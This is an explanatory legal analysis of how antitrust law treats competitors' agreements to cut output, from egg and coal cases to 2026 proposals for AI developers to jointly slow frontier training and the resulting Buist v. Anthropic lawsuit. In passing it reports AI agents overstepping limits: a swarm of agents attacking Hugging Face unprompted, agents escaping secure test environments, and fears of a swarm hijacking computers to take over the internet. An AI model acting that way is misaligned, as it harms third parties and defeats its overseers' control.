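| Trial | Buyers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 2018 | Restaurants and food distributors | A conspiracy to reduce supply, but not an unreasonable one |
| Philadelphia, 2019 | Kroger, Safeway and other retailers | No conspiracy |
| Chicago, 2023 | Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé | A conspiracy that unreasonably restrained trade |

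After the first verdict, the buyers appealed, arguing that a conspiracy among competitors to reduce supply is illegal per se, so the jury's first finding should have been enough. Judge Jordan rejected this argument for the Third Circuit in June 2020 because the certification scheme was not an express agreement to produce less, and its economic effects were too uncertain for a rule that courts reserve for obvious cases. He wrote that the per se rule certainly applies when coordinated action aims to raise prices, but that the buyers had not proved such an aim.

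*The Third Circuit's Scrambling of Precedent in Processed Eggs* (Carstensen, 2023) criticised this ruling, which is hard to reconcile with *Socony*. The early slaughter of hens looks much more like a plain output limit than the space rules do. But the buyers insisted that everything was one conspiracy and never asked the trial judge to rule on the slaughter recommendations separately, so the appeals court considered only the part of the plan that was easiest to justify. A second Third Circuit panel also approved the use of the rule of reason in the retailers' case.

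The Chicago jury reached a different result under the same legal test. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2023), Judge Seeger applied the rule of reason to each of the alleged restraints. The juries could reach opposite answers because that rule left them to decide, from the evidence they heard, whether a restraint did more harm than good to competition. The three juries heard from different buyers, and the food companies in Chicago were suing over processed egg products rather than shell eggs. None of the juries gave reasons, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

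One likely factor is how the jurors dealt with the rise in total supply. Seeger told them to ask whether a conspiracy had made supply lower than it would otherwise have been. If, for example, the national flock grew by 3% but would have grown by 8% without the scheme, buyers got fewer eggs than they would have, even though production rose. The buyers in Philadelphia had made the same argument, but their jury did not find the restraint unreasonable.

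The Chicago jury held four defendants liable: Cal-Maine Foods, Rose Acre and two trade groups, UEP and United States Egg Marketers (Fortune, 2023). The food companies claimed harm from 2009 to 2012 as well, but Just Food reported that the jury found harm only from October 2004 to December 2008.

The defendants then asked Seeger to set the verdict aside. Cal-Maine argued that the producers in the conspiracy had only 15.5% of the market, and Rose Acre argued that the scheme was voluntary. The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024) disputed both points. It argued that buyers can prove harm directly by showing that output fell, and that the relevant market share should include every company that cut supply because of the scheme, whether or not it joined the conspiracy. It also argued that companies often join cartels voluntarily because they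 earn more that way. Seeger refused to overturn the verdict in September 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egg Producers, Trade Groups Denied Judgment in Conspiracy Case* (2024).

The jury had awarded $17.8 million. Volmert's *Jury orders egg suppliers to pay $17.7 million in damages* reported that tripling would bring the award to more than $53 million, but the final judgment of November 2024 came to $43.6 million. The producers filed new motions for judgment or a new trial that December, and the food companies opposed them, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs oppose Cal-Maine Foods, United Egg Producers' request for new trial* (2025). Cal-Maine Foods' annual report of July 2026 listed no decision on those motions and no decision from an appeals court. The defendants have posted security and do not have to pay until the motions and any appeals are over.

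The Philadelphia ruling gave no weight to the hens' welfare in itself. Giving hens more space helped the producers' case because it might have led to more eggs and because certification might work as a quality standard. A rule that was very good for hens but only made eggs scarcer would have been much harder to defend.

### Washing machines

The European Commission has accepted an environmental reason for ending production. In the 1990s the companies that made nearly all of Europe's washing machines agreed, through their association CECED, to stop making or importing the least efficient models. EU energy labels graded machines from A to G, and the agreement removed most of those graded D or below.

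The agreement limited the range of machines, but a company could still sell as many as it liked at any price. Buyers lost the cheapest models, and companies that relied on those models lost more than others. In its *CECED* decision of January 1999, the Commission found that the agreement restricted competition and then exempted it under what is now Article 101(3).

Two calculations supported the exemption. An average household would recover the higher purchase price through lower electricity bills within nine to forty months, depending on how often it washed and what it paid for power. The Commission also estimated that the avoided power-station pollution was worth more than seven times the extra cost of the machines to society. It added that this environmental benefit would have justified the exemption even if buyers had saved nothing.

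That last remark made *CECED* famous, but the case did not depend on it. If the savings on electricity were as large as the Commission thought, buyers were better off anyway. They could have chosen more efficient machines without an agreement, but the Commission thought labels and information campaigns would not achieve as much by themselves. That is plausible for shoppers who look at the price and ignore the electricity bill.

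### Five coal plants

An agreement to close Dutch power stations could not be justified by savings for buyers. In 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government negotiated a national energy accord. As part of it, electricity producers would close five coal-fired plants from the 1980s, three by the start of 2016 and two by July 2017. The plants made up about a tenth of the country's generating capacity.

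The Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition authority, gave an informal opinion in September 2013. It expected the closures to raise the wholesale price of electricity by 0.9%, costing consumers about €75 million a year between 2016 and 2021. It valued the benefit of cleaner air, with less sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot, at about €30 million a year. Since consumers would lose more than they gained, the ACM concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

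It counted no benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions. European power stations need an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU fixes the total number of allowances. If the Dutch plants closed, their owners could sell their unused allowances to a plant in Poland, for example, which could then emit more. Total emissions under the cap would stay the same unless somebody cancelled those allowances.

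The ACM's reasoning on carbon followed from how the trading system worked at the time. Its figure for clean air is easier to question, because it was based mainly on the cost of cutting the same pollution in other ways rather than on the harm to people's health. But that figure would have had to be two and a half times as high for consumers to break even.

The producers dropped the agreement. The government then set minimum efficiency standards that the plants could not meet, and all five had shut by the middle of 2017. Electricity buyers paid for the closures, as they would have under the agreement, but this time a government had made the decision and could be voted out for it.

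In 2015 the ACM considered a plan closer to the egg case. Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat processors wanted to stop selling the cheapest chicken and replace it with meat from birds that had slightly better lives. In a survey, consumers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilo for the improvements, but these would cost €1.46, so the ACM objected. Unlike the American courts, it counted the birds' welfare, though only at the value that shoppers put on it. By 2020 it found that competing supermarkets had introduced better standards than the agreement would have required. The plan had therefore been unnecessary, at least in an industry whose customers could see the improvement on a label.

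### The Wouters exception

Under European law, courts can also consider public aims before they reach the four conditions of Article 101(3). This comes from *Wouters* (2002), a case about a Dutch bar association that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The European Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited competition, since clients might have liked to buy both services from one firm. But lawyers must keep secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, while accountants may have to report what they find. Because the ban served the proper practice of the profession and restricted competition no more than that required, it did not infringe the prohibition.

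The Court extended this reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). The exception was attractive to anyone with a good cause because companies whose agreements fell under it did not have to show that consumers received a fair share of any benefit.

Safety arguments got less help from it. Italy had let a body made up largely of industry representatives set minimum charges for road haulage, on the theory that underpaid hauliers neglect their lorries and drive for too long. In *API* (2014) the Court held that this went further than necessary, because minimum charges had no clear link to safer driving and the EU already had specific rules on driving hours, rest and speed. The Italian hauliers' argument was almost the same as the American engineers', but the European judges rejected it because a better-targeted measure existed, not because safety was irrelevant.

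In *European Superleague Company* (2023), football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, had threatened clubs and players who joined a new breakaway competition. The Court removed most of the remaining scope for the *Wouters* exception by holding that it does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object. Such agreements can be saved only by Article 101(3), with proof of all four conditions. A month later, in *Em akaunt BG* (2024), the Court applied this rule to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar, so no professional aim could take them outside the prohibition.

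This matters for agreements to cut capacity because the Court had classified the Irish beef plan as a restriction by object. Competitors who agree to a similar plan for the public good can no longer argue that their aim keeps it outside Article 101(1). They can still try to show that the agreement is not a restriction by object, as the French banks did in *Cartes Bancaires*.

### Whose benefits count

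Article 101(3) requires that "consumers" get a fair share of the benefits, but agreements for the public good often help people who never buy the product. Under the sustainability chapter of the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, three kinds of benefit can count. Buyers may get a better or cheaper product, as with the washing machines. They may also value knowing that a product does less harm to others, which companies can prove by showing what buyers would pay for it, as in the chicken case. The third is a collective benefit, such as cleaner air, which people receive whether or not they want to pay for it.

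Collective benefits count only if the buyers of the product belong to the group that benefits or largely overlap with it, and only if the buyers' share of the benefit makes up for their loss. The guidelines give the example of drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. If an agreement on cotton clothing reduces pollution in the distant region where the cotton grows, European shoppers don't receive that benefit, so it counts only to the extent that they are willing to pay for it.

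Suppose an agreement costs buyers €100 million a year and brings benefits worth €300 million, spread evenly over the population. If half the population buys the product, the buyers' share of the benefit is €150 million and the agreement can pass. If only a fifth buys it, their share is €60 million and the agreement fails, although society gains just as much. The Dutch coal agreement failed because the total benefit was too small, not because the buyers' share of it was, since almost everyone in the Netherlands buys electricity.

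The guidelines are narrower than the Commission's remark in *CECED* that gains for society would have been enough. They protect buyers from paying for other people's benefits without a vote, but they also make an agreement harder to justify the more widely its benefits spread beyond those buyers.

Some countries have gone further for environmental agreements. A 2021 Austrian law treats consumers as receiving a fair share of the benefits if an agreement contributes substantially to an environmentally sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in its October 2023 guidance that it would count climate benefits to all UK consumers, not just buyers of the product. Neither exception covers public safety in general, and the Austrian law, like the old German permits, cannot override Article 101.

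## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the lawsuit against them

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Claude developer Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down together. His reason was public safety, which the Austrian and British exceptions do not cover. The heads of three competitors responded favourably the same day, and six days later subscribers sued all four companies.

### What Anthropic proposed

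Anthropic had apparently already said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare attributes this pledge to a leading developer, and it seems to come from a June essay on a verified pause by the company's Anthropic Institute. A company that makes this pledge risks little, because it need not stop until the others do. But if a competitor accepted the offer, the two would have something close to an agreement.

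In June, Amodei was also asking for regulation that would mandate tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, and Amodei linked to it when he published his own proposal on 12 September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a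 network of hijacked computers.

Amodei had seen little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
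2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The second step could still produce a joint halt if companies met the limits by promising one another to postpone or shrink their training runs.

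Amodei also expected coordination to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that delays a model by six months on its own may lose customers to a competitor's newer one. If every company delays, none loses customers to the others, which is also why cartel members want an agreement. Safety and self-interest are both reasons to coordinate here, so the essay's wording cannot show which matters more.

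Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Fortune, he suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might let companies compare how long they test a model before release, but it would not obviously protect a promise to delay a release.

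Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a much larger request, in which AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### What the other companies said

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably on 12 September. Two days later, Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but said that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

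These statements show that the companies endorsed a slower pace, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone agreed on one. Altman spoke of starting work on safety, which is not a promise to train fewer models. In the reported remarks, nobody named a maximum size for training runs, a date for slowing down or a penalty for companies that didn't comply. The cartels in earlier cases had usually agreed on at least some of these terms.

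Lehane's remark is harder for the companies to explain, because it describes joint work and not just approval of an essay. The work began before Amodei published his essay. It could have been an exchange of safety research, which need not affect when any company releases a model, or it could have included talks about the pace of development. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so there is less evidence that Musk's company did anything beyond responding in public.

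Companies have also slowed down individually, which does not breach Section 1. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic disclosed a training delay in November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

### Buist v. Anthropic

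Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They allege that the four companies breached Section 1 by making a horizontal agreement to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

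The subscribers argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. Their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the complaint contains only executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. In the airline and shale oil cases, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to argue from parallel cuts or alleged private messages.

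The subscribers also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They say nobody has granted one, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to coordinate. They treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The first inference is fairly weak, since a cautious company may ask for legal certainty before doing something that turns out to be lawful. The second depends on what OpenAI went ahead with, since Altman's refusal proves little about a slowdown if OpenAI only shared safety research.

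The subscribers do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares much of Amodei's fear. He argued that AI could "quickly spin out of human control" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety.

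The claimed harm is that subscribers get less for their money because the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. For example, if an agreement delayed a better model by three months, and that model would have been worth $4 a month more to each subscriber, each would lose $12. A class of 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million, and tripled damages would be $360 million.

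The length of the delay is the hardest of these numbers to prove. Amodei wrote that even after a slowdown, "Progress will still seem fast", so subscribers might see a better model every few months and still have a claim. As in the egg cases, a jury would have to compare what customers got with what they would have got without the slowdown. Developers also change release dates for many other reasons. The subscribers sued less than a week after the essay, before they could point to much delay, so the injunction may matter more to them than the damages.

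The companies did not immediately comment when the suit was filed. There appears to have been no ruling in it by early December 2026.

### Officials and critics

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded to the idea of an exemption on 15 September, before the lawsuit. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers that would protect them from new competitors. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He also said that President Trump would set the policy. Still, the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was clearly not about to offer the exemption. The administration made the same point in its "moat-digging" criticism, which Law360 reported.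 In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from an established company.

Two Republican senators rejected an exemption the same day. At a Judiciary Committee hearing, Josh Hawley said "Absolutely not" to letting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, quotes Ted Cruz calling the companies' position "lunacy" and telling anyone about to destroy the world to simply stop. Antitrust law would allow a company to stop on its own, but Amodei's difficulty was that its competitors would remain free to continue.

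Some senators disagreed with them and had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Similar suspicions had come up in August, when David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slowed the largest companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with revenue below a certain level.

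That partly answers Ferguson's worry about new competitors, at least until they grow large enough for the rules to apply. It does not address his objection to the exemption, which the three or four leaders could use to stop competing with one another even if small companies faced no new rules.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, doubted that Amodei should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that commercial races can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the current one. The company had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, whatever its motives, unless developers outside the agreement caught up. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao went further and called the request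 for an exemption "a ruse", though they still wanted some form of safety talks between the companies.

Amodei blames commercial competition for making the risks more acute, but the EU's antitrust chief takes the opposite view, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. They could both be right about different risks. Competition gives customers an alternative if one company's models prove unsafe, but it also gives each company a reason to shorten its tests. Law360 also reports that a senior US official was milder than Ferguson, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

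### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but does not adopt Amodei's second step. Trump had earlier dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

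The accord gives the subscribers little new evidence of a slowdown, because competitors that agree to have their models audited may release them somewhat later, but each can still train as much as it likes. For the same reason, the companies could not easily present the accord as government approval for slowing down together. Amodei did find support in it for his first step, which is to give outside evaluators access to the companies.

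Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the accord. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

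### From a waiver to legislation

By late November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Meanwhile, Anthropic had on its own begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other steps towards the framework.

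A speed limit set by law would avoid the central problem in *Buist*, because the companies would be obeying the government. It would also bind any developer that refused to join a voluntary slowdown, at least where American law applies.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. They differ in what else the government could limit:

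- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule on release alone would not stop the company from training the next one.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

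The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but 18 months is a long time given that he fears a catastrophic swarm within a year. None of the three proposals is law, so none yet protects companies that agree among themselves to slow down.

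## Would a joint halt on training be judged like a crisis cartel?

The *Buist* plaintiffs have not pointed to a specific limit on training, so a hypothetical agreement is easier to test against the law. Suppose four leading AI developers sign a contract under which, for six months, none of them will start a training run that uses more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. An independent auditor inspects their data-centre records and reports any breach. Each developer may finish runs already under way, train smaller models, and sell its existing models at any price. The developers state in the contract that they need the time for safety research.

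### How the halt differs from a crisis cartel

| | Typical crisis cartel | The six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Plants stand idle | Computing power is scarce |
| What the members limit | Current output, or the plants that make it | Future products |
| Stated aim | To end the members' losses | To make time for safety research |
| Effect on costs | Saves the fixed costs of closed plants | Postpones spending on large runs |
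| Effect on profits | Raises them through higher prices | Could raise or lower them |
| Duration | Months for quotas, permanent for closures | Six months |
| Who would suffer without it | Owners, lenders and workers | The general public |

The companies could not claim overcapacity, because frontier developers compete for advanced chips and TSMC has a "near monopoly" on making them (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A halt would therefore bring none of the savings that come from closing a half-empty plant. The shortage does help the developers, though, because they could use most of their training chips to run existing models. A developer that had set aside 300,000 of its million chips for a large training run could use them to serve subscribers, who might get higher usage limits. The halt could then increase the supply of today's AI services while delaying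 the next model.

Customers could still lose a lot from that delay. Felstead reports the evaluator METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would almost triple in six months. Customers would probably lose less than this suggests, because smaller runs would continue and research done during the halt might improve the next large run.

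The halt's profitability is harder to judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large training run costs each of four developers $2 billion. If all four train, each gains $1.5 billion in new business from its better model, and none takes customers from the others. Each ends up $500 million worse off than if all four had waited, but none will wait alone, because it would lose customers to the other three. The developers would then profit from a joint halt even if they cared nothing about safety. If the new business is worth $3 billion instead, the halt costs each developer $1 billion. The companies' internal forecasts would show which case is more realistic, and any plaintiff would ask for them.

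Six months is about as long as many of Japan's recession cartels lasted. But a recession cartel has a natural end when demand recovers, whereas somebody has to decide when AI has become safe enough to resume training. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The hypothetical contract has only an end date, so the developers could still have the same fears in July and renew it.

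The biggest difference is who would be harmed without the agreement. A fish farmer who sells below cost bears the loss, but an AI system that disabled a power grid would also hurt people who had never paid for AI. Harm to outsiders is a better reason to limit output than the members' own losses, but people usually expect governments, not competitors, to prevent it.

### The per se rule

An American court would first decide whether the halt is a naked limit on output. A subscriber could make a simple argument that it is, since four competitors have promised one another to make less of what they sell and they run no joint business that needs the promise. *NCAA* describes output limits as ordinarily illegal per se, and under *Socony* the court would not hear evidence that the members had good reasons. The trial lawyers' case suggests that an admirable result would not help the members.

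American enforcers have also objected to agreements that slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back equipment that would reduce exhaust fumes. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied.

The developers would answer that judges reserve the per se rule for practices they know well, and that no court has ruled on a temporary limit on AI training. They could cite the Third Circuit's egg decision and add that the halt might increase the supply of existing services. But the developers would have expressly agreed to train fewer large models, and the egg case involved no express agreement to produce less.

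A different design could improve their position. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause only after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The antitrust risk depends on who makes the promise:

- **Each developer decides for itself.** This raises little concern, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
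- **The developers sign a contract with one another.** Felstead sees a "considerable risk" that a court would apply the per se rule. The hypothetical halt belongs here.
- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
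- **A law requires the pause.** Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Separate contracts may not help much if each developer signs only because it knows that the others will. A joint safety project would help more. If the four developers pooled their chips and staff to study dangerous behaviour, they could argue that the halt was ancillary to that work. They would have to explain why the project would fail if they kept training, which would be easy if it needed the chips they used for training and difficult otherwise.

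A similar promise can arise between just two companies. A clause in OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other company would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement. The clause is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

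On the facts of the hypothetical, the per se rule seems more likely than not to apply, because judges are familiar with agreements among competitors to produce less, even if they are unfamiliar with training runs.

### The rule of reason

If the court applied the rule of reason, the developers could at least try to justify the halt. The subscribers would start by showing that the four developers control most of the frontier and that the halt delayed better models. The developers might reply that companies outside the agreement can keep training, just as competition from independent mines helped to save the agency in *Appalachian Coals*. That reply would be weak unless an outsider could match the four within a few months.

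The labs would then need to show a benefit to competition, which *Professional Engineers* makes difficult. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. But Felstead adds that there may be some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who neither buy nor sell it. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

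The possible harm differs in scale, but the Supreme Court has already refused to consider the safety of outsiders, such as people who cross a bridge but did not hire its engineer. A lower court would have trouble explaining why the same principle did not cover AI.

The developers would do better to describe safety as a feature that customers want, as the NCAA did with amateurism. Businesses might buy more AI services if they trusted the models, and subscribers cannot easily judge a model's hidden risks. The subscribers would answer that a cautious developer can already advertise its caution and win those customers. They would also propose less restrictive measures, such as sharing test methods or pausing only the models that fail. The flat six-month limit is vulnerable to that argument because it stops safe training runs as well as dangerous ones.

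One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because this would invite claims for "myriad other such factors". Another thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Both could be right, because most safety cooperation does not limit what anyone produces. Joint testing would probably be lawful under that analysis, but a joint halt on training probably would not be, unless the developers had evidence that it made their products more attractive to buyers.

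### Restriction by object

The four developers also sell in Europe, so they would have to consider Article 101. It expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development or investment, and the halt limits both. Under the Irish beef ruling, the developers could not rely on their motives at this stage.

In July 2021 the European Commission decided a case even closer to a joint halt on training. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission treated this limit on technical development as a restriction by object, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

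The developers could argue that both cases differ from theirs. Under the beef plan, some companies would have left the market for good, and the others would have paid a levy if they grew. The halt would remove no company and would end after six months. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas the developers would be delaying one they think might endanger it. *Cartes Bancaires* requires a court to examine this context before deciding that an agreement is harmful by nature.

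Most of those differences concern the reasons for the halt or how long it lasts. The companies would still be agreeing not to improve their main products as fast as they could, and a European court would probably find that to be a restriction of competition by object.

That finding would also rule out the *Wouters* exception. If a court examined the halt's effects instead, four competitors with a contract might still not qualify, because judges have mainly applied the exception to professional and sporting bodies.

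### The four conditions for an exemption

The developers' best chance under existing competition law is Article 101(3), because European authorities can weigh benefits that American courts ignore. The developers would first argue that a safer model is a better product and that safety research is technical progress. But the contract stops large training runs without requiring anybody to do safety research, so an authority might conclude that it would certainly delay development but might not produce the benefit. The developers could improve the contract by promising to spend a stated share of the freed computing power on safety work and to publish the results. They would also have to address the risk, which Anthropic has acknowledged, that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe.

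Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. This is easier to show for the halt than for an agreement on cotton clothing that helps people in a distant region, because subscribers face the risk of an AI disaster along with everybody else. Suppose 50 million of the EU's 450 million people subscribe, and the delay costs each of them €24, or €1.2 billion in total. Suppose also that a disaster would cost Europeans €9 trillion, spread evenly, so that subscribers would lose €1 trillion. The halt would compensate subscribers if it reduced the chance of a disaster by 0.12 percentage points. If the Commission also counted the benefit to non-subscribers, as it suggested in *CECED*, a reduction of about 0.013 points would be enough.

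These thresholds are very low, so a halt can seem obviously worthwhile to someone who takes the risk seriously. But the developers bear the burden of proof, and nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an event that has never happened. The Dutch authority could estimate the cost of pollution from five coal plants. An authority that accepted a guess about AI would struggle to refuse the next industry that claimed to be preventing a catastrophe.

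The developers could argue that the restriction is indispensable because no company will stop alone. Felstead points out that a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. The Commission accepted a similar argument in *CECED*, which offers some support. This is a good argument for coordination but a weaker one for this particular contract, because a pause triggered by failed tests, or a shared minimum testing period before release, might bring much of the same benefit with less delay.

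The last condition is that the agreement must not eliminate competition. The four developers would still compete on price, service and smaller models, and the fibre producers obtained their exemption partly on a similar argument. The developers would also point to competitors outside the contract, but that would undermine their case on safety. If outsiders can soon build equally powerful models, enough competition remains but the halt does little to reduce the danger. The halt may reduce the danger if outsiders are far behind, but then it also removes most of the competition at the frontier. The developers would have to argue that outsiders were close enough to keep prices down for six months but too far behind to cause the disaster.

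An exemption is therefore possible but unlikely for the contract as written. It would be more plausible for a shorter pause that followed a documented test failure.

### If a public authority orders the halt

Almost all of these difficulties would disappear if a law set the limit, because the developers would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but in June thought it the least likely in the near term.

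The law would have to do more than approve the companies' choice. If a federal official merely praised the contract, the developers would be in the same position as the oil companies in *Socony*. Congress could expressly exempt an agreement it did not require, but it would have to trust the four largest developers to choose a limit for the public's benefit. Congress could avoid that problem by setting the threshold in the statute or directing an agency how to set it.

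*Parker* and *Midcal* suggest that a state such as California could also protect a halt from Section 1 if the state itself set the limit and supervised it closely. The developers might still challenge the state's power to regulate an industry that sells nationwide. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also protect a halt, but that protection would be hard to obtain for a cut in output.

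None of this would automatically protect the developers in Europe. Article 101 applies to agreements that a government merely permits or encourages, but not where a law leaves companies no choice. An American statute ordering the halt would therefore help the developers much more than an American waiver.

The political outlook has changed since Felstead wrote in June. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post from 3 December, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. It also reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed "speed limit" to its own work. A statute could extend such a limit to Anthropic's competitors.

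### Exemption, guidance or neither

Commentators largely agree that a formal halt carries serious antitrust risk, but disagree about whether to change the law. *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), an early analysis by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, concentrates on EU law and suggests ways to design safety cooperation so that it raises fewer competition concerns.

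Felstead wants a narrow legal mechanism and opposes a general exemption for AI companies. One proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the act probably doesn't cover pauses because it excludes output restrictions. It also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research and development, and a training limit fits that description even better. The amendment would allow pauses tied to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review.

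Another draft bill, by the Law Reform Institute, follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. It would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to deal with a risk from frontier models, so one developer could warn another that a model had tried to escape its test environment. The bill probably would not cover the hypothetical halt, because a promise not to train is neither information nor assistance.

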